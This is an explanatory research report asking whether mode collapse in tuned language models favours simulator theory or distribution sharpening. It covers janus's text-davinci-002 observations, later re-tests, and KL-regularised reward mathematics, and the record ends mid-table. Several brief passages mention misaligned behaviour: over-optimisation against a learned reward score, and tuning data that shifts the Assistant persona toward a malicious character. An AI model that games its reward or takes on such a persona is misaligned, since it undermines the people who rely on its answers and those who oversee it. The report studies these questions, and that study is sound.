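# Does mode collapse in language models support simulator theory over distribution sharpening?

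## What are mode collapse, simulator theory and distribution sharpening?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of human writing, which produces a base model. They then tune the base model to answer questions and follow instructions. All such tuning is called post-training. As a side effect, the tuned model's answers to any one prompt resemble each other far more than the base model's did. A large loss of variety of this kind is called mode collapse. The "modes" are the peaks of a probability distribution, and a model that had several likely answers to a question before tuning may have only one afterwards.

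Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of diversity in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release every intermediate version. They drew sixteen answers to each prompt, across fifteen tasks, and estimated how many of the sixteen differed in substance. The estimate was about 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 for the finished assistants. The vocabulary of the answers did not narrow, and on open-ended tasks such as story writing it widened, so the tuned models produced many wordings of the same few things.

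Simulator theory and distribution sharpening are competing explanations of mode collapse. According to simulator theory, a base model imitates the many people and processes that wrote its training text, and tuning causes collapse by narrowing these to a single helpful assistant. According to the distribution sharpening explanation, any procedure that pushes a model toward better or likelier answers will concentrate probability on fewer of them, whatever those answers represent.

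### Probabilities, sampling and entropy

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a model takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This random drawing is called sampling, and it is why one prompt can yield many answers.

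Suppose a user asks a model which pet to get, in one word, and only four answers have any real chance. The temperature 1 column below gives the model's own probabilities. Temperature is a setting the user chooses when sampling. Values below 1 shift probability towards tokens that were already likely, and values above 1 make the probabilities more equal.

| Answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
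|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 50% | 73% | 37% |
| dog | 25% | 18% | 26% |
| rabbit | 12.5% | 4.5% | 18.5% |
| snake | 12.5% | 4.5% | 18.5% |
| Entropy | 1.75 bits | 1.19 bits | 1.94 bits |

Entropy, in the last row, measures how spread out the probabilities are. At temperature 1, the quickest way to find out which answer came up is to ask "cat?", then "dog?", then "rabbit?", which takes 1.75 questions on average, matching the entropy of 1.75 bits. Four equally likely answers would have an entropy of 2 bits, and a model that always gave the same answer would have an entropy of zero. Mode collapse is a large fall in entropy, though real answers run to hundreds of tokens and researchers have to estimate the spread from samples.

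### What post-training optimises

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows what tuning is for by giving a base model and a tuned model the same opening words, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

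Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. They collect examples of prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, as it did with its original training text. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format.

Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model on these choices to give answers a numerical score, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Lambert stresses that this training signal applies to whole answers and marks some as ones to avoid. The score only approximates what people want, and training can over-optimise for it, so developers commonly add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons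 to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate scoring model.

The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers use mostly for mathematics and programming. A program checks the finished answer, and answers that pass earn a reward. Some models skip stages. Two lines of Olmo 3 models go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order, while a third goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

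These objectives affect variety differently. SFT trains a model to match its examples, so if the examples vary, a model does best by varying in the same way. A model trained on a reward can give the same high-scoring answer to a question every time without earning less reward, unless the penalty for drift discourages this.

### Simulator theory

The pseudonymous writer janus set out simulator theory in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. janus argued that a base model is a simulator, rather than an agent that pursues a goal or an oracle that answers questions truthfully, which is how writers on AI had mostly pictured advanced systems. In training, the model learns the regularities by which text unfolds, somewhat as the laws of physics determine how a physical scene unfolds. When someone runs the model on a prompt, it simulates whatever person or process the prompt suggests. janus calls the figures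 in the output simulacra, and this report calls them characters. A character may have beliefs and goals, but that doesn't imply that the simulator has them.

The usual argument for why training on prediction would produce this is that text has authors, and a model predicts text better by keeping track of who is writing it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model must track what each of them knows and wants. On this view, the table of pets describes many people who might have written the next word, rather than one undecided speaker. Some of them keep cats, some train dogs, and a few are children who would like a snake.

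Shanahan and colleagues took up the idea and gave it a name many people now use, a "superposition of simulacra". "Superposition" comes from physics, but here it just means a probability distribution over all the characters consistent with the text so far. They suggest that a language model is more like a performer in improvised theatre, whose character becomes more definite as the scene goes on, than an actor who studies a part and then plays it.

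Shanahan and colleagues compare the character a chatbot plays to the object in a game of twenty questions. A person asks the chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then asks yes-or-no questions about it. A human player would choose an object at the start, but the chatbot doesn't. It generates each answer on the spot, constrained only to be consistent with its earlier answers, and each answer rules out some of the remaining objects. When the person gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one that fits. If the person then regenerates that response, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. This could not happen if the object had been fixed from the start. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a conversation likewise narrows the set of characters the chatbot could be playing, without the model ever selecting one.

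*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns a simplified version of the game into a web application for students. It also compares the game with a variant described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which the object takes shape only through the questions. Shanahan and colleagues themselves point out that the effect is easy to prevent by having the chatbot write down the object in a hidden note before play begins.

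The game demonstrates well that the visible text need not rest on a prior choice, but it is weaker evidence for characters. A sampler with no characters would also name different objects on different draws, provided that several objects fit the answers and none had all the probability. Shanahan and colleagues offer the vocabulary of characters as a useful way to describe behaviour, and do not claim that characters exist as explicit representations inside the network. Their account concerns the base model, before any reinforcement learning, and they remark only in passing that such training can reduce a model's creativity.

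### The selection account

Simulator theory in this form describes a base model. Using it to explain mode collapse also requires a claim about how tuning changes the characters the model simulates. The most developed version of that claim is now the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They say the idea isn't original and list janus and Shanahan and colleagues among their predecessors. In their account, a model learns during pre-training to simulate a wide range of characters, including real people, fictional characters, and both real and imagined AI systems. Post-training then "elicits and refines" one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users mainly interact with.

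The mechanism resembles updating a belief on evidence. Each training example consists of a prompt and the answer that training reinforces. Characters who would give that answer become more probable as candidates for the Assistant, and the others become less probable. If the examples contain wrong medical advice, for instance, it becomes more probable that the Assistant is malicious, or that it is being sarcastic. Marks and colleagues cite a range of experiments in support of this account. After tuning, there is still a distribution over versions of the Assistant, and the text of a conversation can shift it again.

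Their subject is how assistants behave and how training in one area spreads to others, so explaining loss of variety takes one more step of argument. If a base model's answers differ partly because different characters would answer differently, then settling on one character removes that part of the variety. This is the selection account of mode collapse. That part can be large. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses sets of eight, twelve and twenty-three characters. The largest includes a hopeless romantic, a pedant and a moralistic teacher. If all the characters in a set are equally likely, the choice of character has 3 bits of entropy for the set of eight and about 4.5 for the set of twenty-three. Tuning that fixed the character would remove all of this variety but leave the variation among answers the same character could give.

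The persona selection model is harder to test on mode collapse than its name suggests, for two reasons. First, tuning in this theory also "refines" the character it selects. Pure selection would leave the character with its ordinary range of moods and phrases, but a refined Assistant could have narrower habits than anyone in the training text. A loss of variety within one character would then fit the theory about as well as a loss of variety between characters. Second, the theory may be incomplete. Marks and colleagues say they are "overall unsure how complete of an account" it gives. They describe a spectrum of views, from one in which the network has aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask, to one in which it merely runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program. They have agency in mind, but the same reservation applies to variety, because selection does not explain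 any effect of tuning on outputs that doesn't come through the Assistant.

### The sharpening account

Researchers on mathematical reasoning use the phrase "distribution sharpening" when they ask what reinforcement learning does to a model. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) ask whether the trained model is simply a sharper version of its base model or finds solutions that the base model was unlikely to produce. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) write in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that growing evidence favours sharpening for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

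*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) explains how a model can improve just by favoring the answers to which it already gives the highest probability. The right answer can be more likely than any single wrong answer but less likely than all the wrong ones combined. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 30% and seven wrong ones have 10% each, so the model errs 70% of the time. Squaring all eight probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one raises the right answer to 56%. The model becomes more accurate and its answers less varied without it learning any new mathematics, and this explanation doesn't involve a simulated character.

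The sharpening account of mode collapse generalises from this. Optimisation concentrates a distribution over outputs, whatever they represent, and it can do so in three ways.

Power sharpening applies the operation just described to complete answers. It raises each answer's probability to a power above one, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This makes likely answers more likely without changing the ranking. For one-word answers, this is the same as lowering the temperature, so the 0.5 column in the table of pets is an example. Karan and Du prove that the two methods give different probabilities for longer answers, because temperature acts on one token at a time.

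Reward tilting multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, so the ranking of answers can change. If raters' preference for "dog" multiplies its weight by eight and the other weights stay the same, "dog" rises from 25% to 73% and "cat" falls to 18%. RLHF with a penalty for drift trains the model toward this kind of distribution.

Narrow-data imitation can reduce diversity without raising probabilities to a power or optimizing a reward, because the tuning examples are themselves uniform and the model learns to match them. Karouzos and colleagues found a similar pattern in Olmo 3. The line that began with millions of reasoning examples from only two teacher models lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning during SFT, while the line trained on examples from a broader mix of sources was 38% below the base model after its own SFT. The comparison is confounded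 because the second line started from the first line's already narrowed weights and recovered part of the lost diversity, but the direction of the difference is what one would expect if uniform data reduced diversity.

The selection account and the sharpening account can both be true of the same model. If raters prefer the answers that a cheerful professional would write, then making those answers more likely also shifts probability toward cheerful professional characters. The accounts disagree about whether the characters help explain the change, or whether the probabilities would have changed in the same way without them.

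In the pet example, squaring the four probabilities lowers the entropy from 1.75 bits to 1.19. Tilting toward "dog" also lowers it to 1.19 bits, because it yields the same four percentages with "cat" and "dog" exchanged. So does tuning on examples in which "dog" is the answer 73% of the time and the other answers divide as they do under tilting. Choosing, from all the possible speakers, one dog trainer who would answer in those proportions has the same effect. If simulator theory and distribution sharpening both lead us to expect collapse, observing it does little to show which is right.

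## What was observed in 2022, and did it hold up?

The blog post *Mysteries of mode collapse* popularized the term "mode collapse" for language models. janus published it in November 2022, two months after *Simulators*. It compares two of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. janus believed that this tuning used RLHF. janus took the term from generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator that often ends up producing only a few kinds of picture. The post mostly reports observations, because janus moved the planned sections on hypotheses and experiments to a separate draft.

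### What janus saw

In the simplest case, text-davinci-002 was asked "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1 and gave nearly the same answer every time. It began by saying that there is no one answer to this question, and one version ended by leaving it up to the individual to decide. The model assigned most tokens extremely high probabilities, frequently above 99%, while davinci's answers varied far more. "Are AIs real?" produced almost the same template. janus first guessed that the tuning data contained tactful answers to controversial questions, and that the model had learned to give such answers to any question that looked controversial. That would be imitation of narrow data, which requires neither a reward nor a character.

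janus began to doubt this guess after trying to write fiction with the model. The format was greentext, a style from the message board 4chan in which an anonymous narrator, "anon", tells a story in short lines. The narrator was a lawyer working for LaMDA, a Google chatbot, which had hired him through Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who claimed that it was sentient. The story kept ending in the same way, with the lawyer leaving when the plot had barely started. When janus restarted it from a slightly later point, the lawyer still left, and the main difference was whether the Google employee felt disappointed or relieved. OpenAI's tuning examples are unlikely to have included many stories of this kind, let alone stories with this ending. janus concluded that the collapse extends to text quite unlike the tuning data.

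The random-integer test is the easiest to quantify. janus gave davinci and the tuned model, text-davinci-002, a short exchange in which someone asks for a random integer between 0 and 100 and the reply stops just before the number. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Small changes of wording usually left text-davinci-002's favourite in place. Quite different prompts often changed it, usually to 97, 33 or 42, and the new favourite's probability ranged from about 10% to 70%. Apart from the frequent preference for 42, text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers appeared unrelated to davinci's.

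An even spread over the 101 possible numbers has an entropy of 6.7 bits. If one number has a probability of 70% and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.9 bits. If that number has a probability of only 10%, still about ten times what it would have under an even spread, the entropy is 6.4 bits. A model can therefore clearly favour one number while losing very little entropy.

janus thought it unlikely that raters had directly rewarded a preference for 97. People are also poor at choosing numbers at random, so a good imitation of a person should be somewhat uneven. To allow for this, janus tried prompts in which a fair die supplied the number, and text-davinci-002's results were still lopsided.

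janus chose these prompts by hand and did not measure how often collapse occurs across prompts in general. Some prompts did not produce it at all. Questions and instructions were especially prone to it, while other text sometimes drew answers almost as varied as a base model's, and a prompt that imitated a Python interpreter gave fairly even random numbers. The post is good evidence that severe collapse can happen, including in places where the tuning data offers no obvious reason for it. It is much weaker evidence about how common collapse was or which kind of training causes it.

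### The training method was not RLHF

The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". On 19 November 2022, janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after several credible sources said that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus had attributed the model's odd behaviour to RLHF in discussions with dozens of people over several months, and none had objected.

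The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI, when announcing that its InstructGPT models were now the default for customers, said it used RLHF to make its models safer and more helpful. It mentioned only in a side note that the versions available to customers came from a "similar but slightly different" method. OpenAI later described that method, which it called FeedME, as a form of SFT on answers written by people and model-generated answers that human raters scored 7 out of 7. OpenAI did use RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003, released after janus's post.

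The correction doesn't change janus's observations, but it undermines the most obvious explanation for them, that reinforcement learning made the model overconfident. janus had reasoned that training on prediction discourages unfounded confidence, because a model does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, is known to reduce entropy. But text-davinci-002 had learned by predicting example answers. Either those answers were already too uniform, or the model had become confident on prompts where the examples didn't justify it.

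The examples used to train text-davinci-002 may have caused its collapse. According to a comment on janus's correction, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, said the highly rated samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with "probably very few samples from base models if any". If some of those earlier models had gone through RLHF and collapsed, text-davinci-002 could have acquired their habits by copying them. Leike did not say how OpenAI had trained the earlier models, so RLHF may or may not have been the original cause.

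The rating threshold could also have reduced variety by itself. Suppose an earlier model answers a question tactfully 40% of the time and bluntly 60% of the time. If raters give full marks to 60% of the tactful answers and 10% of the blunt ones, out of every 100 answers, 24 tactful and 6 blunt ones enter the training set. A model that imitates this set perfectly will be tactful 80% of the time. The procedure reweights each answer's probability by its chance of full marks, so it performs reward tilting through imitation. SFT and reward-based training therefore differ less than the correction might suggest.

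The selection account can also explain the new facts. If answers that get full marks tend to sound like one patient, noncommittal assistant, training on them is evidence for that character, with or without an explicit reward. So the correction doesn't support either account over the other.

janus maintained that RLHF can cause collapse as well. One example came from an OpenAI paper on learning to summarise from human feedback, in which researchers deliberately trained a model too hard against a learned score for summary quality. The model fitted almost every post into the same template, complete with misspellings such as "postponees". Another model, which OpenAI had accidentally over-trained to be positive, turned every story into a wedding party. Both are cases of excessive training, so they don't establish what RLHF does at ordinary strength.

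### The 2023 re-test

The release of text-davinci-003 made a more direct comparison possible. In March 2023, a team at Conjecture, the AI alignment company where janus had done the original work, published *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. It compared text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 with code-davinci-002, the base model from which OpenAI had made both. The first version had used davinci instead, as janus had, but commenters pointed out that this was the wrong base model. The mistake matters little for janus's random-integer result, because janus had found that code-davinci-002's random numbers were usually very similar to davinci's.

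| Model | Training | Random integer between 0 and 100, on janus's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | Text prediction only | Fairly even, slight preference for 42 |
| text-davinci-002 | Imitation of human-written and highly rated answers | Strong preference for 97 |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | No collapse onto 97 |

The preference for 97 did not reappear in text-davinci-003. The team then compared the entropy of the next token on four prompts. Two came from janus: the short exchange about a random integer, and a longer conversation in which a user asks a friendly AI assistant to think of a number. The other two imitated computer sessions in which Python or a Unix command prints a random number. text-davinci-002 collapsed on both of janus's prompts, but the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy across all four. On a fifth prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random",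 the base model had the lowest entropy. The team conceded that this result was weaker than they had hoped, because text-davinci-002 did not seem to answer that prompt with a number in the range.

Half of the prompts in the main comparison were therefore unlike anything in assistant training, and janus had already reported that a Python prompt largely avoids collapse. The absence of a pattern across the four prompts is little evidence about collapse in ordinary questions and answers. The missing peak at 97 is harder to dismiss, because that test used janus's own prompt.

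The team also repeated the greentext experiment with davinci at a temperature of 0.3. They cut the story off before any mention of leaving and drew ten continuations. Someone left in six, three fell into repetition, and one did neither. Leaving was already a likely continuation for a base model, at least at a low temperature. This makes the greentext result much less puzzling, because tuning could have strengthened an existing tendency rather than created the ending. That would be consistent with sharpening. However, a low temperature suppresses less likely continuations, so the test does not measure how often davinci's narrator would have left at temperature 1.

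The team attributed the difference between the two tuned models to RLHF's penalty for drift, which also limits how far the model's entropy can fall. Ordinary SFT usually has no such penalty. The mathematics supports such a limit, but the team did not claim it was tight, and a loose limit would still allow a large loss of variety.

They used text-davinci-003 to argue against the suggestion that text-davinci-002 had learned its behavior from samples produced by RLHF models. They reasoned that if RLHF samples do not generally show collapse, some other part of the training must be responsible. This argument is weak because text-davinci-003 came later and could not have supplied those samples, and the earlier models that did supply them may have behaved differently.

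After drafting the post, the team read OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which described how RLHF had made the model's probabilities a less reliable guide to whether its answers were correct. The team accepted this as a case of RLHF lowering entropy. So they claimed only that the phenomenon is less clear-cut than readers of janus's post had assumed, and that they knew of no strong argument that RLHF causes more of it than SFT does.

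### gwern's objection

The pseudonymous writer gwern replied that the re-test had probably measured the wrong thing. gwern found text-davinci-003's output much less varied than text-davinci-002's, which was less varied than davinci's. text-davinci-003 would write rhyming verse even when told not to, and gwern spent an evening generating Japanese waka with it without getting a usable poem. text-davinci-002 varied its topics and forms easily. These are one person's impressions, not backed by counts, though gwern noted that nearly everyone who generated more than a few poems made similar complaints.

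The more general point in gwern's reply was that a model may have high entropy, with many plausible choices for each next word, and still reach the same outcome every time. gwern compared this to a chess grandmaster who, against a mediocre opponent, may have several equally good moves at any moment, all of which lead to victory. If every story ends at a wedding, a reader will easily notice the collapse, even though the uncertainty about each successive word can look normal. gwern proposed measuring longer stretches of text, or using embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning, to check whether whole answers cluster together.

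One of the re-test's authors answered that the post was never meant to show that janus's results were wrong. They had tried embeddings, but the method placed similar answers far apart, so they gave up on it.

Later evidence supports gwern's general point. Karouzos and colleagues found that in Olmo 3 the number of distinct meanings fell sharply even though the vocabulary did not narrow. A measure of word choice alone could miss that loss. But the objection has less force against the random-integer result, because the number is nearly the whole answer and next-token probability is the right thing to measure. text-davinci-003 could have shown mode collapse in its poetry without favoring 97 as a random integer.

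The general observation has held up better than the examples that made it famous. gwern suggested that janus might have been "right for the wrong reasons", with specific examples that were coincidental or hard to reproduce. janus came to a similar view in a later review, in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, describing the post's main contribution as popularising a name for the phenomenon and calling the rest "just a case study". janus later added that the post contained more useful concepts than this suggested. gwern's reference page, *Generative AI mode collapse*, now attributes the loss of variety to instruction tuning as well as RLHF.

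### Who connected collapse with a single character?

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus, who also wrote *Simulators*, described a base model's prompt as a window onto many possible worlds. Each new sample fills in facts that the prompt left open, such as what happened earlier, and so leads to a different story. The selection account uses the same picture of the base model. But janus wrote that text-davinci-002 was "not an engine for rendering consistent worlds anymore" and that its behaviour resembled "a coherent goal-directed agent more than a simulator", and did not infer that tuning had selected one character. janus added that the significance of this was still unclear.

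In the selection account, the tuned model is still a simulator, and tuning has changed which character it is likely to simulate. janus suggested instead that tuning might have turned the model into another kind of system. If so, simulator theory no longer applies to the collapsed model, and collapse cannot easily count as evidence for the theory.

Other people interpreted mode collapse as consistent with simulator theory. Jozdien (2022), in *[ASoT] Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior*, argued on 2 December that text-davinci-002 was still simulating, but from a narrower and different set of worlds. On this view, tuning on polite, neutral text makes the model simulate a world in which such text is common. In that world, people answer odd questions evasively, and a lawyer facing a hostile conversation leaves before it becomes unpleasant. Jozdien admitted that the explanation of the random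 numbers was shaky and the whole idea might explain too much. The second worry is serious because almost any repeated answer is typical of some imaginable world, so the theory needs to specify in advance which world the tuning data implies.

Jozdien's account was about worlds, while a commenter on janus's post proposed that tuning narrows the model to a single speaker. A base model must infer from the prompt which of many people it is imitating, but for a model tuned on one pooled set of ratings, the speaker is always the agent those ratings describe. On this view, tuning should remove uncertainty about who is speaking but not about chance events such as coin flips. This is a clear statement of the selection account, but it makes the preference for 97 hard to explain, since knowing who reports a random number should not determine the number.

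Another commenter in the same discussion offered a sharpening explanation, arguing that tuning mainly teaches a model to give its most probable answer wherever it can, because that answer is usually the safest. If a model thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, users want it to answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in four samples out of five and "no" in the fifth. The habit of favoring likely continuations could then carry over to greentexts without changing what kind of system the model is.

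Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, brought the idea of a single character to a wider audience in *Janus' simulators* (Alexander, 2023). He argued that models tuned with RLHF are still simulators, but that they consistently play a particular character, the "Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant". He was describing what kind of thing a chatbot is, and did not offer this as an explanation of near-identical answers.

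In September 2022, before janus's post appeared, Alexander reported the loss of variety in *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, which was based on conversations with janus. It describes a tuned model that almost always picked 63 when asked for a random number, and usually picked 66 otherwise. The model assigned 63 a probability of 36%, but chose it more often than that. Alexander wrote that feedback training seemed to have forced the model "into a specific channel", so that it behaved as though its temperature were lower. He was reporting something janus had already seen, and he described the change in terms of temperature, without mentioning characters. In these writings, the observation came before the explanation by selection, so collapse cannot count as a prediction of the selection account.

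Reinforcement learning researchers already knew that training on rewards can make a system's behaviour too uniform, and they had ways to counteract it, such as adding an entropy bonus. The sharpening account builds on this expectation, so it deserves some credit for anticipating the loss of variety in models trained on rewards. It is less clear how much credit it deserves for text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained by imitation.

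## What does each account predict, and where do the predictions differ?

Both accounts predict a fall in entropy, so a test that distinguishes them has to measure something else, such as which answers the model still gives after tuning, or whether a higher temperature brings back the ones it stopped giving. Writing both accounts as operations on the same probabilities helps us find such tests.

### The base model as a mixture

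Let x be a prompt, y a complete answer, and p(y|x) the probability that the base model gives answer y to prompt x. Simulator theory treats this probability as an average over characters:

p(y|x) = Σₛ wₛ(x) pₛ(y|x)

The sum runs over characters s. The weight wₛ(x) is the probability that character s is answering, and pₛ(y|x) is the probability that this character would give answer y. The weights depend on the prompt, because a message that opens with "Dear Sir" and one that opens with "lol" suggest different writers. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same kind of equation, whose components could be, for example, the sources of the training text.

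Pure selection sets one character's weight to 1 and the others to 0, and leaves every pₛ unchanged. Power sharpening acts on p(y|x) directly, without using these weights. Narrow-data imitation replaces p(y|x) with the distribution of answers in the tuning examples, at least on the prompts those examples cover. If each prompt in the examples has only one answer, a model that fits the examples perfectly always gives that prompt's answer.

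### What reward training does to the mixture

Reward tilting takes a short derivation. Let r(x,y) be the reward for an answer. The usual penalty for drift from the base model is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a tuned model q, KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q/p) over the answers q gives, and it is zero only if q and p are identical. On each prompt, the best tuned model is the q that maximises

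(average reward of q) − β KL(q‖p)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find it, define a target distribution t:

t(y|x) = p(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β KL(q‖t)

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on q, and KL(q‖t) reaches its minimum of zero only when q equals t, so t is the unique best model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and describes it as a known result.

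Now replace p in the target with the mixture of characters. Let Zₛ be the sum of pₛ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all answers, which is the average of exp(r/β) for answers from character s. The target becomes

t(y|x) = Σₛ [wₛ Zₛ / Z] × [pₛ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Zₛ]

Reward training therefore changes each character's weight from wₛ to wₛZₛ/Z, so characters whose answers get higher rewards become more likely. It also shifts each character's own answers toward those with higher rewards. If all of a character's answers get the same reward, only its weight changes. If Zₛ is the same for every character, the weights don't change, and any loss of variety happens within the characters. Most real rewards will change both the weights and the characters' answers.

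In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) analyse a related case in which every answer expresses exactly one perspective. If every answer from one perspective gets at least Δ more reward than every answer from the opposing one, optimal training multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward perspective by at least exp(Δ/β). They also prove that a modified objective can reset how often each perspective appears while keeping the distribution of answers within each perspective the same as under ordinary reward training. In theory, developers can therefore adjust between-character variety without changing within-character variety.

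### Reward training as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, first consider training with no penalty for drifting from the original model. The model that maximises expected reward then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. Korbak et al. call this distribution collapse, and stress that it would happen even if training explored every possible text and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. This is because any probability on a lower-scoring answer reduces the expected reward.

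With the penalty, the target t has the form of Bayes' rule. The base model supplies the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and t is the posterior. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r) is the probability that the text is inoffensive, so t is the base model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive. Zₛ is then the probability that character s writes something inoffensive, and wₛZₛ/Z is the probability that s wrote the text given that it is inoffensive.

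This is close to how Marks and colleagues describe selection, so reward training with a KL penalty can implement a form of selection. But the update also applies to the answers within each character, and it would take the same form if the base model contained no characters. The Bayesian reading therefore gives simulator theory a mechanism but doesn't favor it over sharpening.

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty for reward training's ability to preserve a model's fluency and diversity. How much it preserves depends on β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that a strong penalty makes the update modest, while a very weak one amounts to treating the reward as absolute truth. It adds that in practice an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has drifted a given distance. Real training may stop well short of t, so the finished model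 need not match t, even though the objective leads there.

### When the target itself has one peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask whether the target is diverse in the first place. They compare two answers, y₁ and y₂, so that Z cancels:

log [t(y₁)/t(y₂)] = log [p(y₁)/p(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

If the base model assigns the two answers equal probability, only the difference in reward matters, and its effect is exponential. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with a reward difference of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. The higher-reward answer becomes exp(100), or more than 10⁴³, times as likely as the other, so a good answer that scores slightly lower effectively disappears.

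If the two answers get the same reward, their ratio stays the same as in the base model, whatever the value of β. This is usually the case in mathematics, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong answer gets 0. Suppose a base model gives one correct solution 30% of the time and the only other correct solution 2% of the time. Removing all the wrong answers raises these to about 94% and 6%. The first solution is still fifteen times as likely as the second, and a user who asks only a few times probably won't see the second.

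When two answers differ in both reward and base probability, β determines which is more likely after training. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the answer with the higher reward had the lower base probability. They calculated that the preference should switch at a β of about 0.132, and the switch occurred somewhere between 0.15 and 0.10.

The ICLR 2026 version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describes the target under these common settings as concentrating on "a single high-reward region". Korbak and colleagues use the same target, so the disagreement is about how much variety the penalty preserves at the settings developers choose, not about the algebra. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents complete collapse, since every answer that the base model could give keeps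 some probability. However, an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ will almost certainly never appear when someone samples the model.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. Across a range of penalties, all but one run collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. They then raised the reward for the number the base model produced less often, by just enough to make the two equally likely in the target distribution. Many runs now gave 1 and 2 almost equally often and still followed the required format.

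This is good evidence for the sharpening account on that task, because changing the reward alone restored the variety and the two numbers don't plausibly belong to different speakers. With equal rewards, the target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, a perfectly trained model would still produce both numbers, and it could never come to produce more 2s than 1s. So some of the loss of variety must come from the training process rather than the objective.

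Other researchers attribute collapse to different parts of the procedure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces collapse under pass-or-fail rewards to the direction of the KL divergence, which encourages a model to concentrate on part of the target distribution when it cannot represent the target exactly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward, with the penalty only opposing this effect. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, so that rare successes receive more reward. These explanations differ on the remedy, but none of them requires the model to be simulating a character.

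### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Someone asks what to bring to a job interview, and the base model can answer as either of two characters. An adviser, with a weight of 0.4, suggests a copy of the applicant's CV (a1) or a list of questions (a2) equally often. A joker, with a weight of 0.6, suggests bringing a parachute (j1) three times as often as bringing the applicant's mother (j2).

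The total entropy splits into two parts:

H(Y) = I(S;Y) + H(Y|S)

H(Y) is the entropy of the answers. The mutual information, I(S;Y), is the between-character part, which is the average drop in entropy once we know which character is speaking. H(Y|S) is the within-character part, the average entropy that remains. The table shows these quantities, in bits, for three operations applied to the base model.

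| Model | a1 | a2 | j1 | j2 | Total entropy | Between characters | Within characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1.86 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Cube and rescale | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Select the adviser | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Reward of 4 for the adviser's answers, β = 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.17 | 0.18 | 0.99 |

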